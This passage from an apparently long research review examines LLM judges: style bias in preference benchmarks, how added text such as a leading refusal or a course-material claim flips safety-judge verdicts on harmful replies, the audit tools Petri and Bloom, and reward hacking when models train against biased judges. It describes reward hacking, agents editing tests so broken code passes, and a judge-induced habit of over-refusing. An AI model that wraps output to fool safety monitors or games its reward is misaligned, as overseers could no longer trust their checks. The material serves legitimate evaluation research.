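If both figures cover the same models, the correlations of 0.79 for MT-Bench and −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy imply that the correlation between these two scores is between −0.98 and −0.07. Models with higher MT-Bench scores would therefore have tended to be more sycophantic, though the tendency may have been very slight. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have eliminated this tendency.

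### Before and after preference optimisation

Comparing a model with itself before and after training avoids many of these problems. Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each with supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat). They compared each version before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on preference labels. They used the same set of labels for all three.

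| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu with DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| *Change* | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie with DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| *Change* | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat with DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
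| *Change* | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for UltraChat. The figures above come from its main before-and-after table, but an appendix gives the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score before DPO as 4.4 instead of 9.2, and its safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5. On the appendix figures, safety fell by 1.1 points, so the UltraChat result is not evidence that safety rose or fell.

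The judged score rose in all three cases, and world knowledge fell by more than the margin of error. None of the changes in instruction following was large enough to rule out chance. By Feuer and colleagues' definition, then, DPO did not make any of the models better aligned.

The sizes of the changes are harder to compare because Arena-Hard-Auto reports a win rate, which can exaggerate a mild preference, while the other columns report accuracy. The Magpie model became safer by 5 points and also had the largest gain in judge score. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it doesn't fit the claim that judge scores and safety are unrelated. The margins of error cover only the choice of questions, and training the same model again might give somewhat different scores.

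The judge strongly preferred Magpie after DPO to Tulu before DPO, scoring them 40.8 and 4.3 in the table. But Tulu was ahead by 3.7 points on world knowledge, 5.3 on instruction following and 1.7 on safety. The lead on instruction following is only just outside the margin of error. If it is real, Tulu was the better aligned of the two by the paper's definition. This is stronger evidence for the paper's thesis than the leaderboard correlations, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a much higher judge score doesn't guarantee better results on other measures.

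Feuer and colleagues also tried four other preference-optimisation methods on the UltraChat model. One, IPO, produced the highest judged score (15.7) but the lowest scores for world knowledge (21.3) and instruction following (38.6). Another, ORPO, did slightly better than the original model on world knowledge and instruction following but lost 4.8 points on safety. No method improved world knowledge, instruction following and safety together.

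In the supervised fine-tuning stage, by contrast, models trained on larger datasets scored higher in all three groups, and dataset size predicted scores better than the data selection method did. Arena-Hard-Auto was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern.

### How good is the safety yardstick?

All this assumes SOS-Bench measures alignment better than a judge does. Its safety group is the largest of the three and has the most obvious problems.

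BBQ makes up 45% of the safety items. It consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In some, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. In others, the passage does contain the answer, and the model mainly has to read carefully. SOS-Bench scores BBQ on accuracy alone, while Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a set of standardised safety tests, also reports a bias score.

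Accuracy on BBQ is a doubtful measure of bias. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on the questions with answers in the passage had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranked the models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. If SOS-Bench does weight tests by size, close to half of its safety score comes from BBQ, which may largely measure reasoning.

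Another of the safety tests, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and SOS-Bench counts wrong answers as safe. A model that guessed at random among the four options would score about 75%. This scoring makes sense for checking whether developers have removed dangerous knowledge, but a model that just knew less biology would also look safer. WMDP contributes only 3% of the safety items, so a 10-point change in its score would move the safety score by about 0.3 points.

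A bigger concern is that a model may be able to raise its score by refusing every request, since it would do well on tests made up of harmful requests. XSTest and its Singaporean variant SGXSTest check for needless refusals, but together they have 550 items out of 129,090. Readers therefore can't tell from the combined score whether a safety gain like Magpie's reflects better judgement about what to refuse or just more refusals.

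Some of the "ground truth" probably depends on models as well. Tests such as StrongREJECT and JailbreakHub ask for something harmful and let the model reply freely. These replies have no answer key, so researchers usually have a safety judge label them. Feuer and colleagues list the metric as accuracy but don't explain how they labelled the replies. SOSBench, an unrelated benchmark with almost the same name, does explain this step. It sends models 3,000 prompts about hazardous science and has GPT-5 label the replies that violate the benchmark's policy.

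A benchmark with a proper answer key can still have a bad scoring rule. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, models label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so that model would score 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

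These faults are easy to find and much easier to fix than a judge's preference. Anyone can count the items, drop BBQ or change the metric, and then recalculate the score.

### Knowledge is not honesty

The stand-in for honesty is even weaker, because the "world knowledge" group includes maths, coding and logic puzzles, which makes it a general capability score. Feuer and colleagues themselves call objective measures of the three principles "aspirational". More specific tests of honesty often track general capability too. In *Safetywashing*, scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability.

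Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models that did well on truthfulness tests still lied under pressure. The drop in world knowledge after DPO is therefore not evidence that the models became less honest.

The 1.8-point loss may not be entirely a drop in knowledge. Many of the tests in this group give credit only for an exact match, so a model can lose points by phrasing a right answer in the wrong way. Feuer and colleagues found that such tests can be sensitive to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. One fine-tuned version of the small model Mistral 7B averaged 14.1 on LiveBench with one template and 3.8 with another. DPO changes how a model writes, and the published results don't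 show how much of the loss comes from that.

### Evidence from newer models

Few studies have directly replicated the SOS-Bench comparison, and none appears to have used models and judges from 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare safety tests with human votes, but these can't show how a particular LLM judge would score the models.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models use dangerous capabilities when they act as agents. Its safety score correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The paper takes this to mean that more capable models aren't automatically safer. It also means that a model's popularity with voters barely predicted how it behaved in these tests.

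An older study, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), compared human ratings of four Llama 2 chat models with the models' scores on 160 standard benchmarks. More than 2,000 people rated the models against GPT-3.5. In most areas, models with higher benchmark scores also got better ratings, but they got worse ratings for safety and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Four models are far too few to establish this, especially since they differ mainly in size, and almost any two measures that change steadily with size will correlate strongly, either positively or negatively.

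A larger replication would first have to choose a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues found that tests that claim to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept, which may partly explain why preference benchmarks agree with each other. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it labelled only 4% of the safe records as safe.

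## Are judges of harmful behaviour swayed by presentation?

Safety judges label a single reply as harmful or harmless. Style should affect this task less than it affects choosing the better of two answers. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whether the tone is polite or rude, so a judge could in principle consider only the content. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most safety judges came fairly close to doing so, but a sentence or two of extra text could mislead a few of them.

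### Adding text to an unchanged reply

In many tests of style, a language model rewrites the answers, which can change their substance. *Style Over Substance: Content-Invariant Wrappers Flip LLM Safety-Judge Verdicts* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving every reply unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it.

The 600 replies came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make models break their safety rules. The model had complied with a harmful request in half of them and refused in the other half. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B, all from 2023 or earlier.

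The researchers wrote nine additions. Six made a harmful reply sound safer:

- a disclaimer;
- a reflection on the ethics of the request;
- a block of text that looked like careful reasoning;
- a moral warning at the end;
- a claim that the material was for a course;
- a refusal, followed by the harmful reply anyway.

The other three made a refusal sound dangerous, for example by introducing it as the information that the user had asked for.

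Two of the eight judges, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, were guard models, which screen requests and replies. Three were general chat models, and two were GPT-4o-mini, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a stricter one. The eighth was a simple program that looked for refusal phrases, included to show how a judge that relies only on surface features would behave. One of the additions made it label every refusal unsafe.

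Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of each addition with a flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts that become wrong when the text is added}}{\text{correct verdicts on the original replies}}$$

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini labelled 291 of the 300 harmful replies as unsafe. When a refusal came first, it labelled 58 of those 291 as safe, a flip rate of 19.9%.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this, so some verdicts would change without any added text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had the judges score the original replies three times. The noise floor is the share of replies that didn't get the same verdict all three times. A flip rate below the noise floor is no evidence of a style bias.

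| Judge | Noise floor | Ethical reflection | Refusal first | Course claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 0.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
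| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

(Llama Guard 4's noise floor comes from repeated scoring of replies with added text, because the researchers couldn't repeat the original ones.)

The weaknesses differed by judge. The refusal that worked on GPT-4o-mini hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, whose highest flip rate for any addition was 1.8%. The course claim worked on Llama Guard 4 but not on GPT-4o-mini. The flip rate for OpenAI's guard model never exceeded 1.2%, which is below its noise floor. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts were noisy, but the results don't show that style influenced them.

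Asking the judge again didn't fix the errors. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. When the course claim came first, its verdicts on 11.9% of replies flipped in all three attempts.

Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. These included all 44 cases in which the judge had passed a harmful reply as safe. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabelled a reply containing usable harmful content as a refusal. The annotator who was not an author saw only part of the sample.

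### Tone or a new claim?

Opening a harmful reply with a refusal, or labelling it as course material, arguably changes more than its style, because it adds a statement that the original reply did not contain. The harmful instructions are still there in full, though, and someone who wanted them could use them just as easily.

Zhou and colleagues reported additions that changed only the tone separately from those that made a claim. Tone-only additions, such as a disclaimer or an ethical reflection, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and 0.6% or less of every other language-model judge's. Additions that made a claim flipped about three times as many for the two most affected judges, 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4.

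The evidence that tone alone affects the judges is fairly weak. The rates for the two vulnerable judges are four or five times their noise floors, but no single tone-only addition produced significantly more changes towards "safe" than towards "unsafe" after correction for testing nine additions.

Changes in presentation sometimes made judges more accurate. When a moral warning followed a harmful reply, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had originally missed, and missed none that it had originally caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten more with the disclaimer, and ten more with the block of apparent reasoning. The flip rate counts only new errors, so it leaves out these corrections. Estimating how an addition would change a benchmark score requires counting changes in both directions.

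### Could this change which model looks safest?

Verdicts flipped more often for some models than for others, so the flips could affect a ranking. When a refusal was placed in front of the harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 39% of Vicuna-13B's and 26% of Llama 2 7B's, but on only 8% of those from each of the two GPT models.

Suppose that GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B each complied with half of all harmful requests, and always began with a refusal of this kind. If the judge made no other errors, the measured harmful rate would be about 46% for GPT-4 and just over 30% for Vicuna, so Vicuna would look considerably safer despite behaving no better.

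Zhou and colleagues couldn't demonstrate such a reversal with real scores. The language-model judges gave all four models similar unsafe rates, from 93% to 100%, so the choice of replies alone was enough to reorder them. The judges also disagreed about which model was safest before the researchers had added anything.

The effect also varied by subject. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 46% of the disinformation replies but on none of the 17 about malware and hacking. Llama Guard 4 showed a similar pattern with the course claim. The researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with harmful prose than with harmful content that resembles code. This is plausible, but 17 replies is a very small sample.

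These results cover nine additions and mostly small or mid-priced judges, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The two most effective additions also each combined several elements whose effects the experiment can't separate. The refusal, for instance, was followed by a hypothetical framing. The experiment also doesn't show how often models write this way when nobody is trying to fool a judge. If one model often adds disclaimers or half-refusals before complying and another doesn't, the judge's weakness could affect an ordinary benchmark comparison.

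### Rewriting the whole reply

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tests differences in style closer to those a benchmark would normally contain. It used 100 replies, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases.

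The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each of four specialised safety judges missed.

| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Lists made almost no difference, unlike in the preference tests, where several judges strongly favoured markdown. But HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, missed three times as many harmful replies when they were written as stories. ShieldGemma's increase is also unlikely to be due to chance, but WildGuard's five additional misses could be.

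The same three judges raised fewer false alarms about harmless replies when these were written as stories. HarmBench's judge, for example, wrongly flagged seven instead of eleven. The story format therefore seems to have made these judges more lenient in general. That is still a problem for a benchmark, because a model that tends to answer in stories would get a lower harmful rate than one that gives the same information plainly.

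Human labels can't completely rule out a change in substance here. Annotators chose between harmful and harmless, so a story could be vaguer than the original instructions and still receive the same label. A judge that called the vaguer version harmless might be responding partly to the missing detail. Zhou and colleagues' design doesn't have this weakness, but it covers a narrower range of styles.

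### How much depends on the judge's instructions?

In the stricter prompt, Zhou and colleagues told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7% with this prompt.

The ordinary prompt already had a similar warning. It told the judge to grade content instead of tone, and to count a reply as unsafe if it begins with a refusal but then gives usable details. GPT-4o-mini often failed to follow these instructions. The stricter prompt was shorter and defined harm more simply, but the two prompts differed in several ways, so it's unclear which change helped. The comparison shows that the weakness depends on both the model and the prompt, so results from testing a judge with one prompt may not hold for another.

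The judge's prompt can also change the score when the replies are ordinary. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts. The prompts differed in whether the judge had to check a reply claim by claim or assess it as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an experienced safety evaluator. For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions with different wording but the same definition of harm.

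DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The prompts at these two extremes differed in structure and role as well as wording, but rewording alone changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. For example, the rate was 20.3% with a version that began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with one that began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

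Most of this instability came from copyright requests, such as requests to reproduce protected text. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological threats, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. Averaged over the six models, the total harmful rate varied by about 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they account for roughly 10 of those points.

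One likely reason is that Zhang's prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition fits a request for a dangerous recipe much better than a request for song lyrics. The results for the more dangerous categories are fairly reassuring, although the replies to those requests may also have been easier to classify.

The wording of the judge's prompt changed the ranking of models less than it changed the rates. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model with all 12 prompts. But GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places, so a claim that one of them is safer would depend on which prompt the judge was given.

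Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is most accurate. The paper's check on unreadable verdicts gives a range of 6.4 points for GLM-5, but the main results give 18.6. The check appears to use a different set of judgments.

The number of rules in a prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a reply broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with the rule inside a longer list. The judges were usually more lenient with the list, and became less consistent as it grew. In one example, a chatbot told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Given only a rule on regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke it. Given the same rule within the full Model Spec,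 OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, it found no violation.

The judge's instructions cause this effect, not the reply's style. It matters particularly for alignment audits, where a judge may have to look for many kinds of misconduct in one conversation.

### Judges that read whole transcripts

Deception, sabotage and some kinds of sycophancy may appear only over several messages, or when a model uses software tools. Writing tests for these behaviours by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which language models run and score the tests.

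To use Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction on what to investigate. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the model under test tries to use. A judge model then scores the finished transcript on several safety-related dimensions, and Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. In Anthropic's first demonstration, Petri tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions, covering behaviours such as deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

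These scores are used in decisions about real models. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Earlier auditing agents helped to assess behaviours such as scheming and self-preservation for the Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 system cards, which report the company's tests of each model.

Petri is mainly for finding problems. If its judge rates a transcript as more harmful than it is, a person who reads the transcript can notice the mistake. Rating a transcript as less harmful than it is is a more serious mistake, because people may never read that transcript.

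Bloom, a related tool from Anthropic, estimates how often a known behaviour occurs, so its results depend more directly on the judge. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what the researcher wants to measure.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. It runs the scenarios on the target, playing the user and simulating the tools.
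4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. In the published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 ran and judged 100 conversations per set, with three sets for each model and behaviour. A second judging step summarises each set.

Small biases can matter because of the threshold. If polite wording lowered every score by one point, a transcript that deserved a 9 would still count, but one that deserved a 7 would not. The elicitation rate could fall a lot if many transcripts were near the threshold, or hardly at all if most scores were very high or very low.

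### How well do audit judges match people?

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with the human scores most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, where agreement matters most for an elicitation rate. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where the human score was high and the model's was low, or the reverse.

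This is encouraging, but it rests on only 40 transcripts, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, so the result can't show that the judge is reliable for any particular behaviour. The researchers had also developed the judge's prompt by correcting mistakes they found in transcripts. They acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because those were the models whose mistakes they had corrected.

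A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If the judge gave every transcript two points fewer than people did, the order would stay the same and the correlation would still be perfect, but the elicitation rate would be too low.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom by giving models hidden instructions to behave oddly and checking whether their scores rose. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the normal ones for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often as the altered one. The test shows that the whole system can detect large differences, but it is less informative about subtle cases, where presentation would be most likely to influence a judge.

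Judges also scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models were extremely consistent, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. As with Llama Guard 4, consistency rules out random noise but not bias.

Checks by other researchers have been small too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, compared an LLM judge with people on 73 single responses. Agreement looked good overall (kappa 0.78), and the judge had no false positives, but it missed three of the nine responses that people considered sycophantic. Its labels gave a sycophancy rate of 8%, compared with 12% from the human labels. Because there were only nine such responses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The human raters were also not independent of the study's author. They agreed much better on whether a response was sycophantic than on how sycophantic it was.

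*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), a study of AI agents, used a stricter procedure. A person checked three judges on ten transcripts each without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. One judge, which looked for a single narrow behaviour, matched the person on seven of its ten transcripts. The paper attributes the disagreements mainly to the person misreading the rubric. That may well be right, but if disagreements can be put down to human error after the fact, the comparison can hardly count against the judge. A second person applying the same rubric would have helped to show whether the first person or the judge was wrong.

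Researchers sometimes compare judges only with each other. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit coding agents. They first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it often refused to do the task, so they replaced it with three models from other companies and averaged their scores. The three judges agreed moderately on the behaviours under test, with a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but suitable for more than two raters) of 0.63 to 0.75, though they may share biases.

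Slater and colleagues' main finding was that the auditor's setup strongly affected the results. They looked at reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised one auditor-target pair's average score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. A summary of that benchmark alone produced most of the increase. With an example codebase instead, another pair's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. These differences probably reflect real changes in the target's behaviour, because the auditor created different situations. But a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell whether a model behaved worse, was tested by a more effective auditor or was scored by a stricter judge.

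### Does the judge's own character matter?

Developers now train models to have a character, a stable set of values and dispositions, which could also affect how the models judge. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models with different trained characters score the same stories, and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family, and being from the same family as the author didn't help them recognise its character.

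This result suggests that using a judge from another company doesn't make the scores neutral, because every judge has some character and the choice of judge changes the standard. The implications for alignment audits are less clear. Garg's judges scored stories, where tastes normally differ, whereas an audit judge has to decide whether a model lied or gave in to pressure. A clear definition of misconduct may leave less room for the judge's character to influence the score. But a similar effect seems likely in borderline cases, such as whether a comforting reply to a distressed user is kind or sycophantic.

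### Would a change of style affect an audit?

Zhou and colleagues tested only single replies, and left conversations and agent transcripts to future work. Eiras and colleagues' restyling test also used single replies. The claim that presentation would sway the judges in Petri or Bloom is therefore an inference rather than an experimental finding.

Audit judges could plausibly be swayed by presentation too, because they are also language models with a written prompt, and the transcripts they read contain a lot of the target's own commentary. A model might delete a file without permission and then apologise, or explain how carefully it had weighed the risks. Such passages resemble the disclaimers and ethical reflections that Zhou and colleagues added, but the target would produce them without anyone trying to fool the judge.

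However, an audit judge often has firmer evidence than a judge of single replies. If an agent edits a test so that broken code passes, the transcript shows the edit, whatever explanation the agent gives. There were almost no flips on malware replies, which slightly supports the idea that judges are harder to mislead about code than about prose. Claude Haiku 4.5's low flip rates also suggest that stronger models probably wouldn't be swayed by something as simple as an added disclaimer, though a long and plausible explanation might be more persuasive.

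The risk probably varies with the behaviour. For sabotage, a researcher could rewrite the target's messages, leave its actions unchanged and see whether the score moves by more than the noise floor. Sycophancy is harder to test because tone is part of the behaviour. Excessive praise is sycophantic even when every fact in the reply is correct, so a judge should give a lower sycophancy score if someone rewrites the praise in neutral terms. A fair test would have to change the style without changing how much the model flatters or gives in to the user, and people would need to confirm this.

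## What happens when models are trained to please a judge?

Developers also use LLM judges to train models. A bias that would only distort a benchmark score can then change how a model writes. In the standard procedure, it gets into the model in three steps:

1. A judge reads pairs of answers and labels one answer in each pair as preferred.
2. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher number.
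3. In reinforcement learning, the model under training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards in place of strengths. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_w)-r(y_l))}}$$

This quantity shrinks as the gap between the two rewards grows, whatever produces the gap. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, rewarding longer answers more is an easy way to reduce the quantity. DPO skips the reward model and trains the model directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so it can pick up the same pattern. Some developers skip the labels too and use the judge's score as the reward.

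### When style is cheaper than substance

Suppose a judge's score is

$$J = q + ws$$

where $q$ is substance, $s$ is style and the weight $w$ is 0.5. A unit of training effort can raise style by 1 or substance by only 0.1, because the model already knows how to write headings but can't easily learn new facts. A unit spent on style therefore adds 0.5 to the score, and a unit spent on substance adds 0.1.

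| Effort spent on style | Substance | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The score rises by half while substance stays the same. Six units of effort on substance would have raised the score only to 6.6. Cutting the judge's bias to $w = 0.2$ wouldn't change where the effort goes, because effort on style raises the score more until $w$ falls below 0.1. Real training changes style and substance at once, so substance may improve slowly, or get worse if style displaces it.

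### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference labels, from human votes (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and a model prompted to write good and bad replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

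| Labels | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same band. The share was 15% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a set target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the reward model. The judges' length bias can't fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original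 WebGPT model gave even longer answers, but these won only 48% of the time. Training for length apparently improved something else too, perhaps because the drift penalty discouraged padding with repetition.

The labels in the WebGPT data favoured the longer answer only slightly, 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model had learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer answer. Training could amplify a mild bias in a judge's labels in the same way.

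### Planting a known bias

With a real judge, it is hard to tell which bias a model has exploited, or whether its answers have improved. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored answers against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the combined score and tracked the first judge's score separately.

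In six of eight setups, the model learned to exploit the bonus. When the bonus rewarded self-praise or certain words, the combined score kept rising while the first judge's score stalled or fell. In the other two setups, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, probably because the rewarded feature was too rare in its answers for training to reinforce.

The researchers also ran the models trained on instruction-following tasks through three benchmarks, including Arena-Hard and IFBench, which tests whether answers follow verifiable instructions.

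| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Rubric score plus bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model lost 8 points on IFBench, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that its new habits suited the Arena-Hard judge. In models trained on health questions, however, self-praise lowered both the health score and the Arena-Hard score.

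Models learned to exploit a bonus for a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Models trained on health questions began to exploit a bonus for warm wishes at about step 68, and one for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, at about step 460. Length and formatting often accompany good answers, so a model would probably learn to exploit a judge's preference for them early.

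### Stylistic reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Feuer and colleagues described a stylistic version, in which the 8B fine-tune gave every prompt the same kind of long, instructive answer. A model that has learned to win with structure will use it even for a question that needs one sentence. The Magpie model's large gain in judged score and small loss of world knowledge fit this description, though they don't show which labels taught it the style.

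Models also carry a style over to new questions more easily than a fact. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The judge's knowledge hardly carried over either, and even judges with knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. But when the judge rewarded long answers, the model also wrote longer answers to new questions, in eight out of eight runs.

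The longer answers were sometimes more accurate. After training with one judge, Llama 3.1 8B replied in full sentences to a set of search-engine questions and correctly answered a third of those it had previously got wrong.

Models could also learn firm rules from a judge's mild doubts. One strict judge, which accepted only answers it considered at least 98% likely to be correct, rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, Llama answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. The problem wasn't visible in the overall accuracy and refusal rates. They tested only short factual answers, so it isn't clear whether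 judges' doubts affect longer writing in the same way.

### More convincing wrong answers

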